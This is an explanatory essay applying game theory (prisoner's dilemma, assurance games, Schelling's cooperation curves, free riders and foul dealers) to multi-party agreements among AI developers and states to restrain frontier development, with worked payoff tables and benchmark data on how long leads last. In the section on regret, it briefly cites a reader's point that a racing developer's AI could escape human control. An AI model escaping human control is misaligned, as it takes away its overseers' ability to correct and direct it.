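# Cooperation Thresholds in Multi-Party AI Safety Agreements

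## Agreements among many AI developers and states as a game

In an AI safety agreement, companies or states that develop artificial intelligence accept limits on how they develop it, usually to give safety work time to catch up. If the limits reduce the chance of a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including those who accepted no limits, but the disadvantages fall mainly on those who accepted them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has long been used to study such problems, and news coverage of AI now uses its terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term "prisoner's dilemma" to laboratories and countries that would all be safer if they slowed down together, though any one that slowed alone would risk commercial and strategic defeat. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*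 (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories have since endorsed a slower pace. Each could in theory slow down on its own at any time, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles: competition between the firms, the pursuit of profit, and a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China.

### Parties, restraint and defection

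A party is a company or a state that can join an agreement or stay out of it. The obvious candidates are the few firms that train the most capable models, but an agreement can include others. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories of an accord with the Trump administration, and Nvidia matters to the others mainly because it makes their chips.

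States add a second level to the game among developers. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives, but its model includes only two countries, whose companies follow national policy. A treaty between the United States and China would have two parties but would still depend on the conduct of every large developer in both countries. Most states build no frontier AI and adopt what others have made, so a treaty could have many signatories and still not restrain those who build it.

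The restraint can take several forms, including a cap on the computing power used in training or on the capability a model may reach, a slower pace, and a complete halt, which is the most demanding. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. He also wants compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. He rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable.

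A party cooperates if it keeps the agreed restraint and defects if it develops AI without it. Under a cap, a defector trains a bigger model than the cap allows, perhaps by spreading the work over several data centres. Under a waiting period, it uses a new model too early to help develop the next one, or stretches the exception for safety work to cover ordinary research. Under a testing agreement, it might withhold its strongest model from the testers. Under a halt, any further training is defection. A non-signatory that carries on as before also defects in this sense, although it breaks no promise.

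### The game with two parties

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for every player in every combination of choices. A payoff is a number representing how good the outcome is for that player, counting everything that matters to that player, including revenue, security and the risk of disaster. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep a limit on training. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

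| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoff numbers, and all those in later examples, are illustrative. They give an order of preference and a rough scale, and are not estimates of a company's profits or a state's security.

A's best reply is the choice that gives A the most, given what B does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is the best reply in both cases, so it is A's dominant choice, one that is better for a party whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this table, because in every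 other outcome a developer that cooperates would gain by defecting.

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation around 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects questioned separately. The argument for defecting does not depend on mistrust. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defection is better. Even if B convinced A beyond doubt that it would cooperate, A's best reply would still be to defect.

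Small changes to the table produce different games. Lowering the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 4 to 2 creates an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other does not. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both Nash equilibria. A believable assurance from B now matters a good deal because it changes what A should do.

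Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the original table, so that mutual defection gives 0 and cooperating alone gives 1, turns the game into chicken. Each party then does best by defecting if the other cooperates and cooperating if the other defects. Two developers would be playing chicken if a race between them were so dangerous that each would rather fall behind than race a determined rival.

Which of these games AI development resembles is disputed. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the answer depends on whether the gain from being first exceeds the shared risk of going fast.

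### The game with many parties

A table with a row or column for every choice soon becomes unmanageable with more than two parties, so it is simpler to count how many cooperate. Let n be the number of parties and k the number that cooperate, not counting the party that is choosing, so that k runs from 0 to n − 1. When k others cooperate, a party gets C(k) by cooperating and D(k) by defecting. In the table above, C(0) is 0, C(1) is 3, D(0) is 1 and D(1) is 4.

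An N-person Prisoner's Dilemma is a game that meets two conditions for every party:

1. D(k) > C(k) for every k from 0 to n − 1.
2. C(n − 1) > D(0).

The first condition makes defection the dominant choice, so universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The second means that every party would still be better off if all cooperated than if all defected. Neither condition requires comparing one party's payoff with another's, so a state that measures its gains in security and a company that measures them in dollars can be in the same dilemma.

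Some definitions add conditions. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) also required that each party be better off the more the others cooperate, whether or not it cooperates itself. A stricter version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that every switch from defection to cooperation must raise the group's total payoff. This last condition affects how many parties an agreement should include. If it doesn't hold, the total can peak while some parties are still outside the agreement, much as a job for ten people gains nothing from twenty volunteers. The drawbacks of insisting that the last small developer join may then outweigh the benefits.

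The notation also treats all parties as alike, though AI developers clearly differ. Schelling made the same simplification and suggested a partial fix, which is to count a party as two if it affects others twice as strongly and they affect it twice as strongly. This would work for a very large laboratory, but not for one whose restraint greatly affects its rivals while theirs barely affects it.

The standard example of such a dilemma is the provision of a public good. A good is public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others (non-rivalrous) and nobody can keep others from using it (non-excludable). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the idea to protection against the harms of advanced AI. A company pays for its own safety measures but captures only a fraction of the benefit, so companies and states alike have a reason to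 free-ride on protection that others pay for.

Experimenters often use the public goods game, in which each of n players starts with the same endowment E and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m and divides it equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gives up E and gets back mE/n from its own contribution, which is a loss whenever m is smaller than n. If everyone contributes, each player ends with mE, which is more than E whenever m is larger than 1. When m is between 1 and n, the game therefore meets both conditions of the N-person dilemma. For example, with four players, ten units each and a doubling of the pot, a contributor gives up ten units and gets back five from its own contribution, but if everyone contributes, each player ends with twenty units instead of ten.

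A party with a large enough stake can do better by cooperating even at k = 0, in which case the first condition fails. Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that some states might find it worthwhile to provide part of the good whatever others contribute, for instance by setting and enforcing safety standards.

### What more than two parties add

As Schelling observed, when a game has more than two players, some of the others may cooperate while the rest do not. Much of the difficulty of a multi-party agreement comes from these intermediate cases, which cannot arise when there is only one other player.

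The harm from a single defection can be slight or ruinous. In the public goods game, a defector only fails to contribute. A developer that races while others hold back may also take customers, influence or military advantage from them. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the extreme case a "foul-dealer", a defector who leaves the cooperators worse off than if everyone had defected. His example is disarmament, where a lone holdout can subjugate everyone who has disarmed. The ordinary two-person Prisoner's Dilemma always has this feature (the lone cooperator in the table gets 0, below the 1 of mutual defection). With many parties it depends on the payoffs, and one defector may do the rest little damage. Amodei's view of AI is closer to the severe end. According to Diario TI, he argues for compulsory rules because one company's failure to comply could endanger the public.

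Partial agreements are also possible, because some of the parties may do better by cooperating among themselves than if everyone defected, even though the free riders outside do better still. Whether such a group exists depends on how much outsiders can undo its work. Schelling gave the example of whalers. If enough ships hunt without limit, those who limit their catch gain nothing from it, however many they are. But if whalers want a lighthouse, they need only enough contributors to spread the cost. A jointly financed laboratory for safety tests seems much like the lighthouse, since its results are useful however many developers refuse to pay. An agreement to slow development is more like the hunting limit, because a few fast outsiders could build the systems that the members were delaying.

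Violators are also harder to identify and punish when an agreement has many parties. In a two-party agreement, a party that knows it has complied can tell that any violation was the other's. Among ten parties, a surge in chip sales or electricity use might show that somebody is training above the cap without showing who. Schelling noted that it usually matters for enforcement whether an observer can monitor individual choices or only their sum. Even when the violator is known, a party that retaliates by defecting harms the eight innocent parties too, whereas in a two-party agreement its retaliation would fall only on the violator. Every member also has some reason to leave the punishing, and the burdens it brings, to somebody else.

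### Joining and complying

Cooperation involves two decisions. A party first decides whether to join an agreement, and after joining it repeatedly decides whether to comply. Schelling counted both among the either-or choices he studied: a coalition could impose any number of different restraints, but once its rules exist, a party either joins or doesn't, and either conforms to a rule or doesn't. In a simple game the two decisions are the same, since a player that chooses to cooperate does so. In real agreements they are separate. Joining is normally a public act with a date, while compliance continues for years and takes place largely inside data centres.

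The six companies in the accord with the Trump administration joined before the auditors and standards needed to judge their compliance were in place. They had already signed when officials met them on 3 December 2026 to set dates for putting the accord into practice. According to CNA, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company would also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

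A developer that refuses to sign may also keep to the limit anyway, out of caution or for its reputation. k therefore counts the other parties that keep the restraint, whether or not they have signed. If four members of a ten-member agreement cheat and every outsider defects, each honest member has a k of 5 and receives C(5), rather than the C(9) it would receive if all ten complied. A rule about how many must join before the agreement takes effect does not by itself stop those four from cheating. Inspections and penalties for members do not apply to a developer that never joined, and if they are severe, they may be its reason for staying out.

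## How a cooperating party's payoff falls as others defect

When others drop a restraint, a party that keeps it gets less than it hoped for, by an amount that depends on what each defection takes away. Schelling found a simple way to graph this. He opened with ice hockey around 1970, when players went without helmets partly because many believed helmets would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted that playing without a helmet was foolish, and said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

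### Schelling's two curves

Schelling plotted a party's payoff against the number of others who cooperate, with one curve for cooperating and one for defecting. A party cannot control how many others cooperate, so it can only choose between the two payoffs at that number.

The game is an N-person Prisoner's Dilemma if the D curve lies above the C curve everywhere and the right-hand end of the C curve is higher than the left-hand end of the D curve. Schelling also requires both curves to rise to the right. The vertical distance between the curves is the temptation gap, D(k) − C(k), which is what a party gains by defecting when k others cooperate.

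A horizontal line at the height of D(0) marks what each party gets if everyone defects. The C curve starts below this line and crosses it farther right. The crossing gives the smallest viable coalition, meaning the fewest cooperators who each do better than if everyone defected. If that number equals n, an agreement is worth signing only if everybody signs. If it is smaller, a partial agreement can be worthwhile too. Defection remains the dominant choice for each member, so a viable coalition may not be stable.

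### An example with five developers

Suppose five developers are considering a limit on training. Each one that cooperates makes everybody safer, which is worth 3 to every party, including itself. Keeping the limit costs it 5. It also loses 2 to each defector through lost market share, influence or security, and this is the exposure loss. A cooperator with k others therefore shares in the benefit from k + 1 parties and faces 4 − k defectors:

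C(k) = 3(k + 1) − 5 − 2(4 − k) = 5k − 10

A defector pays nothing and still benefits from the others' restraint:

D(k) = 3k

| Others cooperating (k) | C(k) | D(k) | Temptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | −5 | 3 | 8 |
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

Each defection lowers every remaining cooperator's payoff by 5, with 3 from losing the benefit of the defector's restraint and 2 from the exposure loss. It lowers the payoff of a party that has already defected by only 3. The C curve is therefore the steeper of the two, and a cooperator's payoff drops from 10 when everyone cooperates to −10 when it cooperates alone.

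If everyone defects, each party gets 0. Since k leaves out the party that is choosing, C(2) is each cooperator's payoff in a coalition of three, and it is exactly 0. Four cooperators get 5 each, so the smallest viable coalition is four. A coalition of three still raises the total payoff of all five parties from 0 to 18, but the two defectors get all of it, 9 each.

With c cooperators, the total payoff is 2c², so it rises from 0 to 2, 8, 18, 32 and 50 as c goes from 0 to 5. Each additional cooperator adds more than the one before, and recruiting another developer is never wasteful.

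In the example, the temptation gap narrows as more parties cooperate. A lone pioneer would need an extra 10 to do as well as it would by defecting, while the last developer to join would need only 2. Schelling counted the direction of this change among the main features of such a game, because it affects how large an inducement or penalty must be to get parties to join and stay. In whaling, the gap can widen as more parties cooperate. If no new ships can enter, an unrestrained ship catches more whales the more the others hold back.

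AI development may partly work this way too. In the example, a cooperator loses 2 for each defector, but the defector does not gain those 2. If customers switched from the cooperator to the defector, the defector would gain what the cooperator lost, D(k) would be 5k, and the temptation gap would be 10 at every k. The smallest viable coalition would still be four, because C(k) and D(0) would not change, but it would be much harder to hold together.

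Schelling also noticed that a coalition can be too large. Suppose three of the five developers have bound themselves permanently. The other two get 9 each outside the coalition and would get 10 each if both joined, so they have a reason to make a pact with each other (though each would prefer to stay out while the other joined). If four have bound themselves, the fifth gets 12 outside and 10 inside, so it has no reason to join. The four could change that only by making their restraint depend on the fifth's.

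### Changing the exposure loss

Let L be the exposure loss, which was 2 above. When c parties cooperate, each of them gets 3c − 5 − L(5 − c). The table gives this payoff for three values of L.

| Number of cooperators | L = 0 | L = 2 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | −12 |
| 2 | 1 | −5 | −23 |
| 1 | −2 | −10 | −34 |

With no exposure loss, two cooperators are enough for both to gain, since each gives up 5 and together they produce a benefit of 6 for every party. At a loss of 7, four cooperators break even, and above that, cooperators gain only if all five parties cooperate. At a loss of 8, for example, four cooperators do slightly worse than if everyone defected.

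The exposure loss, L, has no effect on the top row. Whatever L is, each party gets 10 if all five cooperate and 0 if all defect, and a party gains an extra 2 by being the only defector. But L does affect the other four parties after one defects. Their agreement is still worth keeping if L is 0, but not if L is 8.

The coalition needed also grows with the number of developers, n. When L is 2, a coalition gains only if it has more than 1 + 0.4n members, which means at least four out of five, six out of ten, or ten out of twenty. Each additional defector increases the cooperators' losses, so the coalition has to grow by 0.4 of a member to compensate. For any L, this increase per defector is L/(3 + L). It is 0 when there is no exposure loss, as with Schelling's lighthouse, and approaches 1 when the loss is very large, as with his whalers.

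In some cases the coalition must grow faster than the number of parties. Schelling imagined a harbour that clogs up when more than 40 vessels use it at once. With 100 shipowners, the harbour stays clear if 90 agree to operate only a third of the time, because 30 of their vessels and the 10 outsiders' vessels will be using it at any moment. With 120 owners, all 120 must agree, so adding 20 owners raises the required coalition by 30. An AI agreement that fixes its minimum membership as a number could become outdated in a similar way if new developers reach the frontier, and the risk is greater where the exposure loss is large.

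### Free riders and foul dealers

As the exposure loss L rises from 2 to 8, a lone defector changes from a free rider into a foul dealer. Pettit drew this distinction in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory* by comparing the cooperators' position with universal defection, and returned to it in *Free Riding and Foul Dealing* (1986). When L is 2, the four cooperators still get 5 each, more than the 0 they would get under universal defection, so the defector is only free riding. When L is 8, the defector gets 12 but the cooperators get −1 each, less than under universal defection, so the defector is foul dealing. If all parties are alike and there are no ties, a lone defector is a foul dealer exactly when the smallest viable coalition includes every party.

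Free riders and foul dealers also defect for different reasons. A free rider wants to avoid contributing and expects the good to be there anyway. According to Pettit, it would contribute if it knew that the good depended on its contribution. A foul dealer wants to take advantage of those who have cooperated. Telling it that everyone else has disarmed gives it no reason to disarm, because it benefits most from keeping its weapons when others have given up theirs.

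Pettit argued that foul dealing is easier to deter than free riding when the parties will meet again. Suppose the four cooperators threaten to abandon the agreement if the fifth defects. When L is 2, the defector is a free rider, and carrying out the threat would reduce the cooperators' payoffs from 5 to 0, so the defector can guess that they won't do it. When L is 8, the defector is a foul dealer, and carrying out the threat would raise the cooperators' payoffs from −1 to 0, so the defector ought to believe them. Pettit made this point against the political scientist Russell Hardin, who had hoped that conditional threats of this kind would solve free-rider problems in general. Foul dealing is easier to deter only if the cooperators find out in time and can still catch up when they do. If a developer or state gains a decisive lead while the others hold back, the others may not get another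 round in which to respond.

Pettit also described a weaker form of foul dealing, in which a defector leaves some of the cooperators, but not all, worse off than if everyone had defected. Suppose the defector in the example competes directly with one member, which loses 8 to it, while the other three lose 2 each. Those three get 5 and would want to keep cooperating. The direct competitor gets −1 and would prefer that nobody had cooperated. This may be the most realistic case for AI, because two companies that sell coding tools to the same customers are far more exposed to each other than either is to a company that mainly makes chips. A party that cannot tell in advance who will defect, and whose priority is to avoid the worst outcome, may then insist on everyone's cooperation even if most of the others would accept less.

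### Steps and weakest links

The curves so far have been straight lines, which means every defection does the same damage. Schelling often used straight lines but warned that their simplicity biases the analysis, since two of them can cross only once and they never level off. Two other shapes matter for AI agreements. In a step, cooperation produces no benefit until enough parties take part, when the full benefit arrives. In a weakest link, a single defector destroys the whole benefit.

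To compare the three cases, suppose full success is worth 15 to each party, cooperating lowers a party's payoff by 5, and there is no exposure loss. In the straight-line case, each cooperator contributes 3 of the 15. In the step case, each party gets the full 15 only if at least four of the five cooperate, and in the weakest-link case, only if all five do. Each cell gives C(k), then D(k).

| Others cooperating (k) | Straight line | Step at four | Weakest link |
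|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10, 12 | 10, 15 | 10, 0 |
| 3 | 7, 9 | 10, 0 | −5, 0 |
| 2 | 4, 6 | −5, 0 | −5, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 3 | −5, 0 | −5, 0 |
| 0 | −2, 0 | −5, 0 | −5, 0 |

Defection is the dominant choice only in the straight-line case. With a step at four cooperators, a party that knows exactly three others will cooperate does better by joining them, getting 10 instead of 0. Four cooperators and one defector then form a Nash equilibrium, and so does universal defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to an election that a group of supporters can win only if enough of them vote. It adds that the equilibrium with just enough voters depends on good information, because a supporter who has no idea how many others will vote may reason that one more vote is either useless or unnecessary, and stay home.

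The weakest-link case is an assurance game. If the other four cooperate, a party gets 10 by joining them and 0 by defecting, so no one has a reason to be the only defector. The encyclopedia's example is a lake that a single polluter would spoil. The difficulty is being confident that everyone else will cooperate. If a party thinks each of the other four will cooperate with probability p, independently of the rest, it gains on average by cooperating only if 15p⁴ is greater than 5, which requires p to be above about 0.76. With ten parties, p must be above about 0.89. A party that thinks each of four others is as likely to defect as to cooperate should defect, because the chance that all four cooperate is only 1 in 16.

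A weakest link and a foul dealer affect a cooperator in much the same way, since a single defection by either leaves the cooperator worse off than if nobody had cooperated. But a weakest link that defects gets 0 instead of 10, while a foul dealer gets 12 instead of 10. Reassurance may therefore be enough to prevent a weakest link from defecting, but not a foul dealer.

Shared safety research and jointly financed tests probably come closest to the straight line with little or no exposure loss, because contributors mostly give up money and staff time. The line is likely to flatten, since the first few contributors will pay for the most useful work. When each contribution adds less than the one before but costs the same, the temptation gap widens as more parties join, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Brennan and Brooks. The opposite happens in the five-party example. Contributors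 can also face an exposure loss. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures also advance capabilities, in which case a developer that shares its results may be helping a competitor that shares nothing.

The benefit of a common testing standard may jump at a threshold. The standard could do little good while only two developers follow it, but a great deal once enough follow it that customers and regulators expect it of everyone.

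For a training cap, a slowdown or a halt, the shape of the decline in a cooperating party's payoff depends on how dangerous a single unrestrained developer is. Suppose each defector has the same independent chance r of causing a catastrophe. With d defectors, the chance of avoiding one is (1 − r)^d. If r is 2%, one to five defectors leave a chance of about 98%, 96%, 94%, 92% and 90%, which is nearly a straight line. If r is 90%, the first defector reduces the chance to 10% and the others can do little further harm, which is close to a weakest link. People who disagree about how dangerous the next generation of models will be therefore also disagree about how many developers a halt must include. Those who think r is small can accept a partial agreement that lowers the risk somewhat, while those who think it is large expect a halt to achieve almost nothing if even one developer holds out. Whether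 any developer would want to hold out depends on how much it counts the catastrophe as a loss to itself.

Caps and halts also cause the exposure loss that shared research mostly avoids, because defectors keep improving their models while cooperators stop improving theirs.

### How exposed AI developers are to one another

The exposure loss combines money, influence and security. No benchmark measures it directly, but benchmarks give some idea of how long a developer could hold back before others caught up. Much of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

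Models now hold first place only briefly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead at just over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is longer. A developer that waited alone could well lose first place before the period ended, although it could still sell its new model in the meantime.

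The seven-week median is for individual models. Companies stay in front for longer, because a company that replaces its own leading model with a better one keeps its lead. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a score of 158 with a confidence interval from about 155 to 166. Epoch AI also found that the best models have been improving by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A developer that stood still would therefore fall behind that trend by about 0.6 points in two weeks and by less than 4 points in 90 days. Differences of that size are hard to distinguish from measurement error.

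Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, matter to an agreement because no one can recall them once they are released. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag in months depends on the method, since gaining 8 points at a rate of 15 points a year would take more than six months. It also depends on the task, and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

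An open model can also match a closed model from only a few months earlier and still score far below the best closed model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different composite score and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

For an agreement between states, the gap between the United States and China matters more. According to Epoch AI, whose data end in December 2025, American developers have produced every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Some of the strongest open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, so the lag may since have been closer to four months than to seven.

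The figures suggest that it is too simple to assume a cooperating party loses a constant 2 to every defector. If one leading American laboratory holds back and another doesn't, the loss could begin within weeks. A developer four months behind that kept up its usual pace would halve the gap during a two-month restraint and would need four months to close it. Cooperation among the few leaders may therefore be viable for a short restraint even if followers defect, but over a long one the followers' defection becomes a serious loss to the leaders. This holds only if followers pose no threat until they catch up, which is doubtful in commercial competition.

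Customers do not always need the best model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic (multi-step, autonomous) tasks that took Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion. If so, a developer that holds back could lose business to cheaper models that are still behind its own.

That revenue comes to about $1.25 billion a week, but a week's pause wouldn't cost that amount, because a company that stops training still sells its existing models and saves or redirects some of its computing power. It loses money later, if its next model is late and customers have gone elsewhere in the meantime. Estimating that loss requires knowing what those customers would have done had the model arrived on time, which neither the capability scores nor the revenue total shows. They also don't measure a state's loss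 of military advantage, which might come from a few abilities that count for little in a general index.

The measurements also come from a period when developers were racing, and followers might slow down if the leaders stopped. Followers can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI has asked whether Chinese and open-model companies can compete with the frontier this way. To the extent that they rely on distillation, a halt by the leaders would leave them without better models to copy, and their past rate of catching up would overstate how much the leaders would lose by holding back.

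## Whether defection is the dominant choice in AI development

The payoffs in the five-developer example make defection the dominant choice by construction. Real developers and states may not face such payoffs, though many commentators assume they do. Exame's *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026) calls accelerating the dominant strategy for AI companies, however much their executives believe in the risks. Dasdan (2025) makes the same claim for any number of parties in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, arguing that each party does better by accelerating whether the others race or hold back.

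Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A party gains by moving ahead, whatever the others do.
2. The gain is larger than the added risk that the party brings on itself.
3. The party's choice does not change what the others choose.
4. No later response by the others cancels the gain.

If the gain exists and outweighs the risk, D(k) exceeds C(k) for every k. But this comparison holds everyone else's choices fixed, and developers watch each other for years. Showing that defection is dominant therefore also requires ruling out that one developer's choice influences the others or provokes retaliation.

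### What a party gains by moving ahead

A defector takes the lead if the others hold back and avoids falling behind if they race. In the example, the fear of falling behind is the much stronger motive because the temptation gap is widest when everyone else defects. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers.

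The case that defection is the dominant choice is strongest if a lead compounds. A developer whose models do most of the research on their successors might turn a few weeks' lead into a permanent one. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) contrasts this with overfishing, where the gains from defecting shrink as the fish run out. AI capability does not run out with use, so the temptation to defect would not fade in the same way.

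Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* doubts that any lead would last. The leader might get a month or two before fast followers found their own techniques, especially since the companies can hire each other's workers. Epoch AI's finding that the median lead lasts about seven weeks is consistent with this.

Short leads weaken the argument for dominance less than they seem to. Defection is dominant if it brings any gain at every k, and seven weeks in first place is worth something. Past short leads are also weak evidence about a period of rapid self-improvement, which would be unlike the years that Epoch AI measured. But a small risk can outweigh a small gain, so the size of the gain matters a good deal once risk is taken into account.

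In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, Basu sees no reason for the United States to develop AI at full speed even if China refuses an agreement. He points out that atomic bombs were used in war only while the United States had a monopoly, and that nuclear restraint took hold only after other countries had the bomb. That may be a reason for the world to prefer a balance of power, but it does not show that the United States would do better by giving up a monopoly, as a reply to the dominance argument must.

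### Whether the gain exceeds the added risk

A catastrophe would harm everyone, while the party that risks it keeps the commercial or military gain. A party that counts only its own losses will therefore take risks that the group would refuse. This is the best defence of the claim that the gain exceeds the risk, but it has a limit, because a developer that causes a catastrophe is also one of its victims. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that this can restrain even two firms that care only about profit, since a catastrophe would end their profits for good.

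In the five-developer example, each cooperator adds 3 to everyone's payoff through ordinary safety benefits. Suppose each defector also imposes an expected catastrophe loss, x, on every party, including itself. To calculate x, multiply the increase in the chance of a catastrophe from one more defector by the amount a catastrophe would reduce a party's payoff. If one more defector raises the chance by five percentage points and a catastrophe would reduce the party's payoff by 100, x is 5.

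When k others cooperate, a cooperator faces 4 − k defectors. If it defects instead, there are 5 − k, counting itself. The payoffs become:

C(k) = 5k − 10 − x(4 − k)

D(k) = 3k − x(5 − k)

The temptation gap is now 10 − 2k − x, which is lower by x at every k. An expected penalty for defecting would lower it in the same way. The table gives the gap for six values of x. Cooperating is the better choice where the gap is negative. The last column gives the critical mass, the number of other cooperators at which cooperating becomes a party's best reply.

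| x | k = 4 | k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1 | k = 0 | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | none |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | −9 | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

Below 2, defection remains the dominant choice. Between 2 and 10, the developers are in an assurance game, and each one's best choice depends on how many others it expects to cooperate. Above 10, cooperation is dominant, so a developer should hold back even if all four others race.

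At x = 5 the payoffs are as follows.

| Others cooperating (k) | C(k) | D(k) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 7 | cooperate |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | cooperate |
| 2 | −10 | −9 | defect |
| 1 | −20 | −17 | defect |
| 0 | −30 | −25 | defect |

Universal cooperation, worth 10 to each player, and universal defection, worth −25, are both Nash equilibria. The tipping point is three cooperators and two defectors. Each cooperator then has only two fellow cooperators and would do slightly better by defecting, while each defector has three cooperators to join and would do slightly better by cooperating. Whichever group moves first determines which equilibrium the game reaches.

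Critical mass is a stricter test than the smallest viable coalition. At x = 5, two cooperators get −20 each, rather than the −25 they would get if everyone defected, so the smallest viable coalition has fallen from four to two. The pair would still break up, because either member could get −17 by leaving.

A developer rarely knows how many others will cooperate. Because the curves are straight lines, its best choice depends only on the average number it expects to cooperate. At x = 5, it should cooperate if it expects more than 2.5 of the other four to do so, which means an average chance above 62.5% for each.

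*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a party cannot estimate such chances and that its ignorance favours racing. The essay recommends minimising the greatest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what a party gets and the best it could have got. A party that pauses may end up permanently subordinate to a secret defector, while one that defects risks only sanctions or a military strike. At x = 5 the rule favours defection, since the greatest regret from cooperating is 5 (when nobody else cooperates) and the greatest from defecting is 3 (when everybody else cooperates). In the assurance range, however, these regrets are 10 − x and x − 2, so the rule favours cooperation once x exceeds 6. A reader raised much the same objection, that a defector also loses if its AI escapes human control. The author accepted that the prize would then be a lottery, but replied that nobody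 could verify whether a pause was improving the odds.

Similar ranges appear in a different game. In the race used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development each round, and from the fifth round onward the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company that has made more progress wins a prize of 100, but then faces a risk of a setback that depends on how often it chose the unsafe option. Within any single round, the unsafe choice is better because the risk comes later. Over the whole race, the equilibrium depends on the greatest possible risk of a setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares a company that always chooses safe with one that always chooses unsafe. If that risk is below about 52%, the only equilibrium is for both companies to choose unsafe. Between 52%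 and 92% there are two equilibria, one with both safe and one with both unsafe, and above 92% only the safe one remains.

These cut-offs are high because a reckless winner risks only its own prize and does no damage to the other company. Under these payoffs, a race is also not always a dilemma. Two safe companies get 59 each, and two unsafe ones get 68 each before accounting for the risk. If the risk is below about 13%, both companies would rather race than hold back together, so neither needs an agreement.

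### When the others are already racing

So far we have assumed that each defector adds the same x, however many others defect. This cannot hold when the danger is great, because a catastrophe can happen only once. If the others will probably cause one anyway, another defector adds little to the risk.

Suppose again that each defector has an independent chance r of causing a catastrophe. Adding a defector to d existing ones changes the outcome only if those d cause no catastrophe, so the new defector adds r(1 − r)^d to the total risk. If r is 50%, the first defector adds 50 percentage points and the fifth adds about 3.

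The next table shows how large a developer's loss from a catastrophe would have to be for cooperating to become its best reply. Losses are in the same units as the example, where universal cooperation is worth 10.

| Chance that one defector causes a catastrophe | Loss needed if all four others cooperate | Loss needed if all four others race |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 542 |
| 50% | 4 | 320 |
| 90% | 2.2 | about 111,000 |

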